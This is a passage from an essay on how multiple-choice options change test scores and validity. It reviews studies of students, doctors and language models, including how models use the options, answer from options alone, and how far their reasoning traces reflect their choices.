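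Some of that relationship would appear even if both formats measured a single ability. If multiple-choice scores have a reliability of 0.75, adjusting for them still leaves a quarter of the variation in the ability unexplained, and open answers would reflect part of it. The relationship would suggest that the formats measure different abilities only if it were larger than this unreliability alone would produce.

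Van Wijk, van Blankenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying academic success and underperformance*, analysed exams at Leiden that mixed short-answer and multiple-choice questions, and compared how strongly each part was related to students' average grades. Among 902 first-year students, a rise of one standard deviation in the short-answer score went with a rise of 0.63 standard deviations in average grade, holding the multiple-choice score fixed. The figure for multiple choice was 0.36, although most of the assessments behind those grades were multiple-choice, which ought to have favoured that part.

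This large difference has at least three possible explanations. Producing answers may draw on an ability that matters throughout a medical degree. The short-answer questions may have measured the same ability with less noise, which would be enough to give them more weight, and they separated strong from weak students better in all the exams. The two parts also used different stems, so the short-answer questions may simply have been better. In addition, the average grades included the courses whose exams the researchers compared, so part of the relationship is circular.

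I think the defenders are right about short factual questions that make sense with or without options, at least when the purpose is to compare students. They have much less support where an open question asks for an argument, a piece of writing or a choice among many defensible actions. Both sides also rely on students mostly learning to recognise and produce the same material together. Sam and colleagues have argued that students who practise many past questions become good at choosing answers without understanding the topic in depth. If many students did this, the correlation between choosing and producing answers would fall even if the test stayed the same. That correlation need not hold at all for language models, which learn very differently.

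### Ranking people and saying what they can do

Even a perfect correlation between scores with and without answer options would not justify every use of a score. If options added exactly 15 points to everyone's score, the correlation would be 1, and every student would keep the same rank. But a student who scored 80% with options could produce only 65% of the answers. A report that this student "can do 80% of these problems" would be false if "do" meant solving them without options.

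The gain from options also doesn't have to be the same for every student. In the American exam, 35 of every 100 answers were wrong without options, and adding options reduced that number by 15, or 43%. This is a net figure, since options also mislead some students, but it is very close to the 42.7% from the British schools. The table applies the 43% rate to three imaginary students and compares the results with a flat gain of 15 points.

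| Answers the student can produce | Score if options add 15 points | Score if options recover 43% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55% | 66% |
| 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 95% | 89% |

Both patterns give a correlation of 1, but in the last column the weakest student gains 26 points and the strongest only 9, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 23. The Leiden scores look more like this column. In the first-year course, their standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 15.7 points without options and 12.2 with them. In the second-year course, it was 23.9 without options and 19.7 with them.

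When scores from the two formats correlate highly, either format works for uses that depend only on order. A medical school that wants the best 100 of 1,000 applicants will choose mostly the same people with either one, and either can be used to predict which of two students will do better in the next course. But a high correlation doesn't make the formats interchangeable for judging how much of a subject somebody has mastered, or for comparing this year's scores with last year's after a change of format. The size of the gap between two schools is also unreliable, because answer options may shrink it without changing the order.

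An exam board can allow for the answer options by setting a higher pass mark, if it knows how much they help. Sam, Millar and colleagues (2022), in *Standard setting Very Short Answer Questions (VSAQs)*, tested whether examiners make this allowance. They asked 23 teachers at Imperial to estimate what proportion of barely competent new doctors would get each of the 50 questions from the British study right, with and without the options. The average of such estimates becomes the pass mark.

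Teachers who saw the correct answers set a median pass mark of 61% for questions with options and 50% for questions without them, and the typical teacher lowered the mark by about 14 points. Teachers who judged the questions without seeing the answers did not lower the mark significantly, and their median was 61% with options and 64% without. The groups were small, but the result suggests that people underestimate how hard it is to produce an answer unless they can see the correct one.

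Even the teachers who saw the answers may not have adjusted enough, since students gained 21 points from the options on the same questions. A student who could produce half of the answers would be on the borderline of passing the exam without options. With the average gain, the same student would score 71% on the exam with options and pass by ten points.

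## What do people do with the options, and does it weaken the score?

Options raise most students' scores, but a higher score doesn't show how the student used them. Researchers have studied how people answer three kinds of multiple-choice test, and they disagree about how much using the options weakens the score. On intelligence tests, crossing out wrong options seems to make the score a poorer measure. Similar habits do little visible harm on school mathematics tests, and researchers haven't yet measured the harm on medical exams.

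### Constructing the answer or eliminating the others

The most detailed evidence comes from figural matrices, which many intelligence tests use to measure reasoning. The stem is a three-by-three grid with geometric figures in every cell except the last. The figures follow rules. For example, in each row, the circles in the first two cells might add up to those in the third, while an arrow makes a quarter turn from each cell to the next. The examinee has to find the rules and choose the figure that belongs in the empty cell. The best-known test of this kind, Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, offers eight options for each item.

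In the late 1970s the psychologist Richard Snow described two ways of solving such problems. In constructive matching, the examinee works out the missing figure from the grid and then looks for it among the options. In response elimination, the examinee compares the options with the grid and discards those that don't fit. The two strategies produce different eye movements. Someone who constructs the answer studies the grid for a long time, turns to the options late and seldom looks back at the grid, while someone who eliminates options turns to them early and keeps alternating between them and the grid. Bethell-Fox, Lohman and Snow observed both patterns in 1984 in people solving geometric analogies, and Vigneau, Caissie and Bors observed them in 2006 in people taking Raven's test.

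Other researchers have asked people to think aloud or to fill in questionnaires about their methods. Von Gugelberg and Troche (2025), in *Individual Differences in Strategy and the Item-Position Effect in Reasoning Ability Measures*, report that people who construct the answer get higher scores than people who eliminate options, whichever way researchers identify the strategy. But people may eliminate options because they can't construct the answer, so this finding doesn't mean that they would do better if they stopped.

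Snow and his colleagues found that people switched to elimination when a problem involved more rules than they could hold in mind, and later researchers have called it a fallback strategy. In a questionnaire study by Gonthier and Roulin (2020), people eliminated more as the items of Raven's test got harder, but those with a larger working memory, the capacity to keep information in mind while using it, kept constructing answers for longer. Jarosz and colleagues (2019) also found less construction on harder items, but in their study people with a large working memory were more likely to construct answers from the very first item. That item is easy and probably didn't overload many people, so some of the difference between people may be a habit they bring to the test.

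Von Gugelberg and Troche tried to observe the switch directly by recording the eye movements of 210 people, who had 30 minutes for 36 items of Raven's test. People who reasoned better tended to construct more. But three standard measures were inconsistent about how strategies changed during the test. Towards the end, people alternated less often per second between the grid and the options, which suggests more construction. However, they also turned to the options after a smaller share of their time on an item, which suggests less construction. The share of time they spent on the grid showed no clear trend.

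Part of the conflict may arise because the first measure divides the number of alternations by the time spent on the item. Someone who alternates 10 times in 20 seconds on an easy item and 20 times in 60 seconds on a hard one has a lower rate on the hard item, despite alternating twice as many times. People may also mix the two strategies, such as by glancing at the options to see which features vary and then working out only those features from the grid. Von Gugelberg and Troche suspect that problem solving is more nuanced than a choice between two strategies. In their data, the change in strategy wasn't related to reasoning ability, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that weaker reasoners fall back on elimination as the items get harder.

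### Making elimination harder, or impossible

If eliminating answer options lets people answer correctly without the reasoning the test is supposed to measure, blocking elimination should improve the test. Researchers usually check this by measuring how well the scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, a correlation they call convergent validity.

In *Reducing response elimination strategies enhances the construct validity of figural matrices*, Arendasy and Sommer (2013) first compared people who used different strategies. Among 418 participants, scores reflected fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems) less strongly for those who eliminated options than for those who constructed the answer. In a second study, with 1,890 participants, they redesigned the wrong options to make elimination harder, and the scores became a better measure of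 intelligence. The second study is more convincing because people who chose different strategies in the first may also have differed in other ways.

Redesigned distractors still leave the correct figure among the options. In *Preventing Response Elimination Strategies Improves the Convergent Validity of Figural Matrices*, Becker, Schmitz and colleagues (2016) tested a version without options. They randomly assigned 151 university students to one of three versions of a 38-item test, all with the same grids. In one version, students built the missing figure on a computer by clicking on symbols from a set of 24, which allows almost 17 million combinations. The other two versions had nine options per item. In one of these, most distractors broke one of the grid's rules, for example by adding shapes down the columns instead of along the rows. In the other, the distractors looked like the correct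 figure but had some parts turned or missing.

| Version | Average score | Correlation with intelligence test | Correlation with working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students build the figure | 44% | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Options that break the rules | 54% | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Options that look alike | 58% | 0.53 | 0.35 |

Building the figure gave the highest correlation with both measures, but the size of the improvement depends on which version it is compared with. The rise from 0.12 to 0.61 is large, while the rise from 0.53 to 0.61 is small and could easily be due to chance. Only 96 of the students took the intelligence test, or about 32 per version if the groups were equally represented. With so few people, a correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.45.

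The order of the two versions with options, ranked by their correlation with intelligence, also fits the theory poorly. Becker and colleagues expected that well-designed distractors could reduce elimination, and they added an "all the others are wrong" option because earlier researchers had suggested that it would discourage elimination. Yet the version with rule-breaking distractors had the lowest correlation with intelligence. Its scores had a reliability of 0.91 even though they correlated only weakly with the intelligence test. This could be an example of Messick's point that irrelevant variance can be reliable, or the small sample may have produced an unusually low correlation.

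Random guessing could account for some of the higher scores. A group that can solve 44% of the items and guesses among nine options on the rest would score about 50%. Becker and colleagues doubt that guessing explains the lower correlations, because the two versions with options gave the same chance of a lucky guess but had very different correlations. Their other argument, that most success rates were far above one in nine, is weaker because people need to guess only on the items they can't solve.

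The difficult items give better evidence of elimination. All three groups scored between 62% and 65% on items with a single rule. On the seven items with four or five rules, students who built the figure averaged 24% correct, compared with 38% for those given rule-breaking options and 53% for those given look-alike options. Blind guessing would have raised the 24% to only about 32%. The number of rules also mattered less when students had options. Its correlation with the share of students who solved an item was −0.49 when they built the figure, −0.35 with rule-breaking options and a statistically insignificant −0.15 with look-alike options.

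A list of eight figures can't vary enough to require every rule of a complicated item. If each rule governs one part of the figure and that part is either right or wrong, three rules produce exactly eight combinations, but five rules produce 32, so a test maker with room for eight must leave out 24. If all eight options agree on two of the five parts, the examinee can ignore the rules for those parts. The examinee can also reject a figure as soon as one part is wrong, so never has to keep all the rules in mind at once. Solving the items then takes less of the reasoning and memory that made them hard.

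*Manipulate Me* reports a similar experiment with a different kind of item, in which people imagine a cube turning in space. It compared versions with and without options, using the same stems, among 146 German high-school students. Scores correlated with a broad intelligence test at 0.57 when students constructed their answers and at 0.17 when they chose from a list. But difficulty also varied much more without options, with 2% to 95% of students solving each item, compared with 37% to 63% with options. This wider range may have helped to separate the students, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to stopping them from eliminating options.

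Construction-based tests are now well established, and *Rethinking rule diversity in figural matrices* (Weber, Jelen and colleagues, 2026) reports reliabilities of 0.87 to 0.96 across earlier studies. Their correlations with school grades and level of education are lower, at 0.13 to 0.32, so a format that correlates more strongly with intelligence tests doesn't necessarily predict other outcomes well. Weber and colleagues also tested whether such items need a different rule for each part of the figure. In a sample of 258 people, scores on items that sometimes repeated a rule correlated at 0.87 with scores on items that never did, and the two kinds of item were similarly valid.

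The computer records every click in a construction-based test, so researchers have evidence of how people reached their answers as well as the answers themselves. In an earlier study that Weber and colleagues describe, people who more often jumped to another rule before finishing the current one tended to score lower (r = −0.54).

### Can elimination be a sign of ability?

According to Becker and colleagues, validity drops because elimination compensates for weak reasoning. People who can't construct an answer still get some items right by eliminating options, so their scores come closer to those of better reasoners.

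However, compensation alone isn't enough to weaken the score. If elimination turned the same share of each person's failures into correct answers, it would only compress the scale, as the options did for the imaginary medical students, and the scores would correlate just as closely with an intelligence test.

The score's correlation with an intelligence test falls if elimination helps some people more than others for reasons unrelated to their reasoning ability. One person may have learned on a test-preparation course to look for the odd one out, and another may think it improper to look at the options first. Suppose people can construct 44% of the answers on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and elimination gives them the right answer to an average of a quarter of the remaining questions, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If these two shares are independent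 and the second is unrelated to intelligence, a correlation of 0.61 falls to about 0.52. These spreads are invented, but they show that moderate differences in test technique could noticeably lower the correlation.

Elimination can also add information, because people who can't construct the answer differ in how much they know. Suppose an item has three rules and eight options that cover every combination of right and wrong parts. An examinee who has found no rules has a one in eight chance of guessing the correct option. Each rule found eliminates half the remaining options, so the chance rises to one in four with one rule and one in two with two, and an examinee who has found all three is certain of the answer. If examinees had to build the figure and only a complete answer earned a mark, those who found two rules would score zero, like those who found none. With options, those who found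 two rules earn more marks on average, though luck also makes each mark less informative.

*Construction and Validation of the HeiQ* (Pallentin, Danner and Rummel, 2023) describes a test of 48 matrices that uses such combinations. A common flaw in other tests is that each distractor is the key with one part changed. The key then shares more features with the other options than any distractor does, so an examinee can find it by counting features without looking at the grid. When the options cover all eight combinations, each part is right in four options and wrong in four, so counting doesn't help. The examinee's choice also shows which rules they probably applied correctly. In Pallentin and colleagues' sample of 76 people, scores correlated at 0.81 with Raven's test and at 0.73 with the reasoning part of the intelligence test that Becker and colleagues had used. So options don't have to ruin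 a matrix test, though Raven's test also has options, and part of the 0.81 may reflect a shared skill in using them.

Elimination can be noise or a sign of ability, depending on how the examinee rejects an option. Rejecting a figure because it breaks a rule takes some of the reasoning that the test measures, while rejecting it because it looks unlike the others takes none. But even checking figures against the rules lets the examinee deal with the rules one at a time, so a test maker who counts keeping several rules in mind as part of reasoning ability will want to prevent it. Consistent with this, Becker and colleagues found that scores correlated with working memory at 0.54 when students built the figure and at most 0.35 when they had options.

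### Trying out answers in mathematics

In school mathematics, an examinee can often test an option by putting it back into the problem. In one question from the SAT, the American college admission test, 70 theatre tickets cost $50 in total, with adult tickets at $1 and children's tickets at $0.50, and students had to find the number of children's tickets. A student might write two equations and solve them, or might try an option such as 40 and find that 40 children's tickets at $20 and 30 adult tickets at $30 give the right total. This second method, called verification, proves the answer because only one number fits.

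For a College Board report, Katz, Friedman and colleagues (1996) filmed 55 high-school students thinking aloud as they solved 20 SAT problems, ten with answer options and ten without. The two sets had the same structures but different stories, so that no student solved the same problem twice. Students got an average of 7.6 out of 10 right with options and 7.0 without.

The researchers had expected students to try out or estimate answers when they had options and to use equations when they didn't. They compared three pairs of problems where having options made a large difference to scores with three pairs where it made a small difference. The table divides the students' methods into conventional ones, such as writing equations, and unconventional ones, such as estimating or testing possible answers. It leaves out the few solutions the researchers couldn't classify.

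| Effect of options on scores | Method | Correct with options | Correct without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Conventional | 81 of 105 (77%) | 75 of 118 (64%) |
| Large | Unconventional | 26 of 49 (53%) | 6 of 31 (19%) |
| Small | Conventional | 76 of 101 (75%) | 72 of 113 (64%) |
| Small | Unconventional | 44 of 58 (76%) | 35 of 49 (71%) |

On the problems where options made little difference, students used unconventional methods almost as often without options (30% of solutions) as with them (35%). Without options, they made up a plausible answer, checked it against the problem and adjusted it. For the ticket problem, a student might try 35 children and 35 adults, get $52.50, and realise that there must be more children. Students can therefore test candidate answers even when a test isn't multiple-choice. Those who did so on these problems were about as successful as those who used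 conventional methods.

On questions where the options made a large difference, unconventional methods account for 20 of the 28 extra correct answers. Katz and colleagues trace most of this to a geometry problem that many students solved by estimating an area in the diagram. A rough estimate seldom gave the exact answer, but it was enough to pick the nearest option because the options were far apart. A test maker could have removed this advantage by putting the numbers closer together.

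The options also helped students who never meant to use them. A student who solves the equations, makes a slip and gets 45 will notice if 45 isn't on the list. Among students who first worked on the problems without options, Katz and colleagues counted 43 wrong answers on the three problems with a large difference. Of these, 22 were missing from the options in the multiple-choice version, which would have given those students a reason to look for their mistake. This may also be why students who began with the multiple-choice half of the test went on to score 7.5 out of 10 without options, while those who began without options scored 6.5.

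Such warnings complicate the contrast between constructing and eliminating, because a student who works entirely by constructive matching can still gain from the list. They would help explain why students using conventional methods did better with options in both groups of problems. The researchers couldn't settle this from the films, since they often couldn't tell whether the options or something else had made a student start again.

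Katz and colleagues concluded that the differences in difficulty came more from how the test makers wrote the options than from different ways of thinking, and that multiple-choice questions of this kind should measure much the same thing as their open versions. In their next study, *Effects of Response Format on Difficulty of SAT-Mathematics Items: It's Not the Strategy* (2000), Katz, Bennett and Berger found that the choice of strategy didn't explain the effect of format on difficulty. How well students understood the written question mattered more, both for the method they chose and for their success.

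In a later experiment, 64 undergraduates thought aloud while solving mathematics problems with the same stems in both formats. Problems without options were again harder. With options, students used a greater variety of strategies, worked backwards more often and guessed more. The experimenter judged multiple choice adequate for ranking students but preferred open questions for finding out how they think.

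This is more compatible with Katz and colleagues than it seems, because options can lead students to change their methods without making the new methods more successful than the old ones. Trnavac and Luzanin (2026) found that pupils in the older grades of primary school mostly solved problems directly and seldom worked backwards, even when the format allowed it. The format still affected their performance, so something other than working backwards must have contributed.

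These mathematics studies compared how many problems students solved and how they solved them. None checked, as Becker and colleagues did, whether scores agreed better with another measure of the ability being tested when there were no options. In the matrix experiment, the version with look-alike options raised scores by 14 points but lowered the correlation with intelligence only slightly, so the size of a score gain doesn't reliably show how much validity is lost. The SAT evidence suggests that testing answers is part of ordinary mathematical problem solving, but it doesn't prove that scores are equally valid with and without options.

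### Ruling out diagnoses

Medical exams often describe a patient, in what test makers call a clinical vignette, and ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. Licensing boards treat high scores as evidence that a doctor reasons well about patients.

Physicians also eliminate possibilities at work, by listing diseases that could explain the symptoms and looking for findings that rule some of them out. Suppose a vignette describes chest pain and one of the options is pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart that often hurts less when the patient leans forward. An examinee who thinks pericarditis is less likely because leaning forward brings no relief is reasoning as a physician would, unlike one who rejects it because it was the answer to the previous question.

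In *Exploring examinee behaviours as validity evidence for multiple-choice question examinations*, Surry, Torre and Durning (2017) asked how much examinees do of each. Three medical students, five doctors in specialist training and six senior physicians answered 15 vignette questions from an American self-assessment programme, in three timed sets of five. After each set they described how they had reached their answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions using dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive recognition from slow, deliberate analysis.

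Surry and colleagues found both kinds of clinical reasoning, much as the theory expects with real patients. They also found reactions to the questions themselves and test-taking behaviours, some of which seemed "inauthentic" to clinical practice. They took this as some support for interpreting exam scores as measures of clinical reasoning, but left open how the test-taking behaviours relate to performance. These behaviours may raise scores, as elimination does on matrices, if examinees use them only after clinical reasoning has failed, but they may change almost nothing if examinees use them to double-check answers they already know.

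With only fourteen participants, the study can show that a behaviour occurs, but not how common it is among the thousands who take a licensing exam. The participants also described their thoughts only after finishing five questions, so some may have remembered their reasoning as tidier than it was. And a description of clinical reasoning doesn't establish that the examinee could have answered without seeing the options. With a real patient, the physician has to think of pericarditis before ruling it out, and may not think of the right diagnosis at all.

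### Why the damage differs between tests

Elimination does most harm when it lets examinees skip what the test is meant to measure. A matrix is difficult because examinees must find several rules and combine them, and the rules are already combined in the options. In the ticket problem, a student who tests the number 40 skips the algebra but still has to understand how tickets, people and prices are related, just as a student writing the equations would. Skipping the algebra matters a lot in a test of algebra but little in a test of solving practical problems with numbers. A physician who rules out a listed disease on clinical grounds didn't have to think of it first, and how much that matters depends on whether the exam is meant to measure that step.

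The harm also depends on who benefits. If nearly everyone checks the answer options, and does it about as well as they solve equations, the scores will rank people much as a test without options would. If only some people know the trick, or if it works for reasons unrelated to the subject, people with the same ability will get different scores.

Much of this depends on how the distractors are written. The geometry problem in the SAT study had options so far apart that students could choose the right one by eye without calculating, just as a badly designed matrix lets people answer without working out the rules. If the four areas offered had been close together, the same students would have had to calculate.

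## What do language models do with the options?

Researchers have to infer how a person answered a question from eye movements, films and the person's own account. With a language model, they can hide the question, hide the options or choose when the model sees them, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Two papers from 2025 used these advantages and reached opposite conclusions. One describes models that reason over the options as exploiting the test, while the other finds that much of what models do with the options requires the skills the test is supposed to measure.

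### Reasoning before or after the options appear

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models, 11 of them reasoning models, on 15 benchmarks in subjects such as science, mathematics, economics and programming. They varied what they showed each model and when it reasoned.

| What the model sees | What it does |
|---|---|
| Question only | Reasons, then writes its own answer |
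| Question and options together | Reasons, then picks an option |
| Question first, options later | Reasons without the options, then names one at once |
| Options only | Reasons, then picks an option |

To make the comparison fair, Raman and colleagues removed questions that refer to their options, such as those containing "which of the following", and questions whose written answers their grading program couldn't mark. On the rest, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they could reason with the options in view than when they had to write an answer. The paper reports an even larger difference for reasoning models. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 must be an exception, because it wrote the correct answer to 77% of the questions and so could gain at most 23 points.

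They conclude that multiple choice is still a good guide to how models perform without options, as long as a model does all its reasoning before it sees the options. This applies mainly to models that can then pick an option without reasoning further. Most reasoning models can't, so they reasoned again when the options appeared and scored higher than when they had seen the options from the start.

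Naming an option immediately also causes errors. Some models wrote the correct answer but then picked a wrong option, at rates from under 1% for one Llama model to 67.5% for Qwen2.5 32B. Raman and colleagues therefore counted a question as correct if either the written answer or the chosen option was right. This score can't be lower than the free-answer score, so the two agree partly because of how it is calculated.

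In another version, they replaced the correct answer with "No other option is correct" in some questions. The models again reasoned before seeing the options. When the correct answer was missing, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose "No other option is correct" in 58% of cases and a wrong option in the rest. It seldom rejected all the other options when one of them was correct. The model seems to have relied quite often on the correct answer being listed, although it might have got some of these questions wrong in any format.

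### Exploitation or partial knowledge?

Raman and colleagues measure exploitation with a formula:

> E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

A_MC is the share of questions a model gets right with options, A_FT is the share it gets right by writing free text, and k is the number of options. If a model gets 90% of four-option questions right with the options and 60% without them, E = (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.20, or 20 extra correct answers per 100 questions.

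E is zero when A_MC equals A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k. A model gets this score if it correctly answers every question it can answer without the options and guesses blindly on the rest. In the example, such a model would get 60 questions right without the options and 10 of the other 40 by luck, or 70 in total. The actual score is 90, and the formula counts the difference as exploitation.

But a model that can't write the answer may still know enough to rule out some options. If it eliminates two of the four on each of those 40 questions, it will score 80%, and E will be 0.10 even though the model has used only its knowledge of the subject. E would be positive for people too, since the British medical students in the 2019 study did much better than chance when they saw the options for questions they had failed to answer.

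*ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a benchmark about training neural networks, offers weak support for the assumption that models either know an answer or guess. Its designers varied the number of options from one to ten and modelled accuracy as a + (1 − a)/k, where k is the number of options and a is the share of questions that a model is certain of. The formula accounted for at least 94% of the variation in each of four models' scores. However, it can fit well even when the assumption is false, because any language model scores 100% with one option and much less with ten. Under the signal detection model described earlier, an examinee who is never certain, but whose faint impressions lead to the right answer 64% of the time with two options, would score about 48% with three options, 33% with five and 20% with ten. The formula would account for 98% of the variation in this examinee's scores, although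 the examinee has only partial knowledge.

Strict marking of free answers also raises E. Raman and colleagues' program accepts a number only if it equals the correct answer rounded to as many figures as the model gave. If the correct answer is 12.34, a model that writes 12.35 gets no credit, but with options it would find 12.34 on the list. The code in their appendix is stricter than their description, because it reads 12 as 12.0 and rejects it, although 12.34 rounds to 12.

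They did check how often models picked the option nearest to their own wrong answer. This behavior explained about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. The share was higher for some other models, reaching 86% for Gemma 3 12B. In the example above, the model gets at least 30 of the 100 questions right only with options. If 23% of those 30 were near misses that deserved credit, the free-answer score would rise to 67% and E would fall from 0.20 to 0.15.

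More generous marking can show how much near misses matter. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, gave models 670 calculation problems about the atmosphere. The models either chose from four options or saw no options and wrote a program to compute the answer. The researchers marked the computed answers with several margins of error. They report the gap between the two formats on a slightly different scale, so the table converts it to E, using the most generous margin.

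| Model | With options | Computed, within 5% | Computed, within 20% | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 60.0% | 61.9% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 49.6% | 53.0% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% | 0.29 |

Widening the margin from 5% to 20% added only two or three points, so slightly inaccurate answers explain little of the gap. Faulty answer keys explain more of it. When the key is wrong, a model that calculates correctly gets no credit, but it may still pick the key from the list because no other option is closer to its answer. After Ran and colleagues removed the 19 of 67 problem templates that had faulty keys, E still ranged from about 0.09 to 0.20 across six models. Having to write a program probably didn't cause the gap, since capable models did about equally well on a similar set of problems when they answered in prose.

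The options sometimes helped a model reach the right answer from a wrong calculation. On problems it got badly wrong without options, the model often calculated the same wrong value with them and then chose the nearest option, sometimes after writing that its result wasn't on the list. A 20% margin doesn't catch these cases. They resemble the SAT geometry problem that students solved by eye, and they show no partial knowledge that would justify the mark.

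E is also hard to compare between models, because it can't exceed (1 − A_FT)(k − 1)/k, which falls as A_FT rises. With four options, o3's E couldn't have exceeded 0.17 even with a perfect score. Raman and colleagues found the highest values among small reasoning models, and they acknowledge that this is partly because the larger ones had less room to improve.

### Answering without the question

A positive E shows that options helped by more than luck, but it doesn't show how. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, studied this in an extreme case, where a model sees the options but not the question. They gave 12 models 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, with and without the stem. Every model did well above chance on the options alone. GPT-5 did best on ARC, a school science benchmark, choosing correctly 55.7% of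 the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

When the models saw only the answer options, reasoning improved accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. When they also saw the question, reasoning improved accuracy in 27 of 36 according to the paper's introduction, or 25 according to its results section.

This seems to conflict with Raman and colleagues' finding that even their weakest reasoning model did better than their best non-reasoning model when shown only the options. But they compared different models, whereas Balepur and colleagues turned reasoning on and off in the same model. Reasoning models may do better for other reasons, such as knowing more.

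To find out how the models chose, one of the researchers read 180 reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen3 model produced the traces while answering ARC questions with the stem hidden. The researcher identified five strategies and also marked traces that didn't support the model's answer.

| What the trace does | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalls a fact | It is true that living things need energy to survive |
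| Eliminates a false option | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Names a pattern | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Infers the question | The question probably asks how to get reliable results |
| Uses a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |
| Doesn't support the answer | No prediction is possible, but the model picks D |

Balepur and colleagues count only the shallow cues as a way around the question. The models more often used other strategies, which relied on knowledge or reasoning that the item was meant to test, or on skills beyond it. In one trace, for example, a model given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium guessed that the question asked for a renewable resource and picked trees. This required knowledge of which resources are renewable. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original in 83% of the cases where it got the right answer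 and 9% of those where it got the wrong one. The researchers compare the models to a student who makes an informed guess from partial knowledge.

In the same trace, the model also considered aluminium, the only metal, but preferred trees because questions about renewable resources seemed more common in schools. Here it relied on knowledge about tests, which a pupil who can read the question doesn't need. The boundary between a pattern and a shallow cue is a matter of judgment. In another example, the stem asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. The researchers called this shallow, and when they replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle. But choosing the only item that doesn't belong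 in a kitchen isn't very different from choosing the only renewable resource, except that renewability happened to be what the question was about.

The sample is small for such fine distinctions, and a second researcher labelled only 20 of the traces, with 93% agreement. The paper states that shallow cues and inconsistent reasoning both predicted wrong answers, but its table supports this only for shallow cues (p = 0.002, against 0.067 for inconsistent reasoning). In a second set of traces, from the benchmark MMLU, no strategy predicted success or failure. The standard errors in the table are less than half the smallest size that a regression on 180 traces could produce, so even the result for shallow cues may be weaker than it looks.

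A trace may not describe what produced the answer, either. Balepur and colleagues tested this in three ways. Models usually gave the same answer whether they answered directly or reasoned first. GPT-5 correctly identified the option a model had picked from its trace more than 90% of the time. When the researchers planted odd features in 42 questions, such as a duplicate of the correct answer or the word "banana" as an option, the models always either mentioned the oddity or changed their answer.

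These checks make it unlikely that the traces are meaningless, but a model that picked an option first and then invented a reason could pass the first two. The third check used obvious features, so a model might still respond to subtler ones without mentioning them. The researchers treat the traces only as "soft evidence".

### Knowledge of the subject, of tests or of the question itself

Chandak and colleagues showed that options contain subtle cues. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone, and tested it on questions it hadn't seen in training. On MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%, it scored 41%, compared with 23% without this training. The training used only sets of options, so it could hardly have taught the model much about academic subjects. Most of the increase probably came from learning how correct options tend to differ from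 distractors, many of which GPT-4 Turbo had written. On the older MMLU, which has four options written mostly for human exams, the trained model scored 39%.

This doesn't show that models use such cues in an ordinary test. A model that can work out the answer from the question doesn't need them, and Chandak and colleagues point out that a model may ignore them. When Balepur and colleagues read traces for the same questions with the stem restored, they still found some use of shallow cues, but usually after the model had solved the problem. In one trace, the model's reasoning included the point that some of the speeds offered for a turtle were implausibly high. Students do much the same when they check a result against the options.

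Subject knowledge seems to matter more in an exam for Ukrainian judges. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) removed the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer from their options alone, which left 8,128 questions with four options each. Ovcharov then showed newer models only the options. GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%, GPT-5.4 34.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 32.0%. Most of the other models were close to chance.

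A score above 25% doesn't by itself show that a model has read the options. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, but it answered "A" 92% of the time, and "A" was the correct answer slightly more often than the other letters. Ovcharov therefore calculated what each model would score from its preference for certain positions alone, and subtracted that from its actual score. This left half a percentage point for Llama and 26.5 points for GPT-5.6.

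Simple cues can't explain an advantage of that size. Across the full set of questions, always choosing the option with the most words scores 30.1%, and searching Ukrainian legislation for the exact wording of the options does worse than guessing. Many distractors are wrong in ways that only someone familiar with the law would notice. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and the correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions". A distractor has "various" instead of "minor", which isn't the law's wording. A model with enough knowledge of the civil code could reject that option without the question.

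Under Balepur and colleagues' scheme, this would count as recalling facts or eliminating false options. Ovcharov regards it as a flaw, because such a score measures whether a model recognises plausible legal statements rather than whether it can reason about law. They disagree more about what the test should measure than about what the models did. The model that rejects "various" has shown something relevant if the test is meant to measure whether candidates know the civil code, but not if it is meant to measure whether they can apply the code to a stated problem.

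Ovcharov's experiment also supports the finding that reasoning adds little when the question is missing. An instruction to reason step by step raised Sonnet 4.6's score from 73.8% to 80.5% with the question, but only from 34.3% to 38.8% without it, a gain that could be due to chance. DeepSeek R1 reasoned at length and stayed near 25%. When Ovcharov gave GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 only the options from a set of Swiss law exams, both fell to chance. Those options only point to numbered statements in the stem, such as "i and iii", so they contain nothing for a model to recognise.

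Memorization is harder to rule out, because Ukraine published its questions and answers in July 2024, before developers trained the strongest of these models. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced a hidden distractor almost word for word in 8.6% of the cases tested, which suggests some exposure, but it did no better on those questions than on others.

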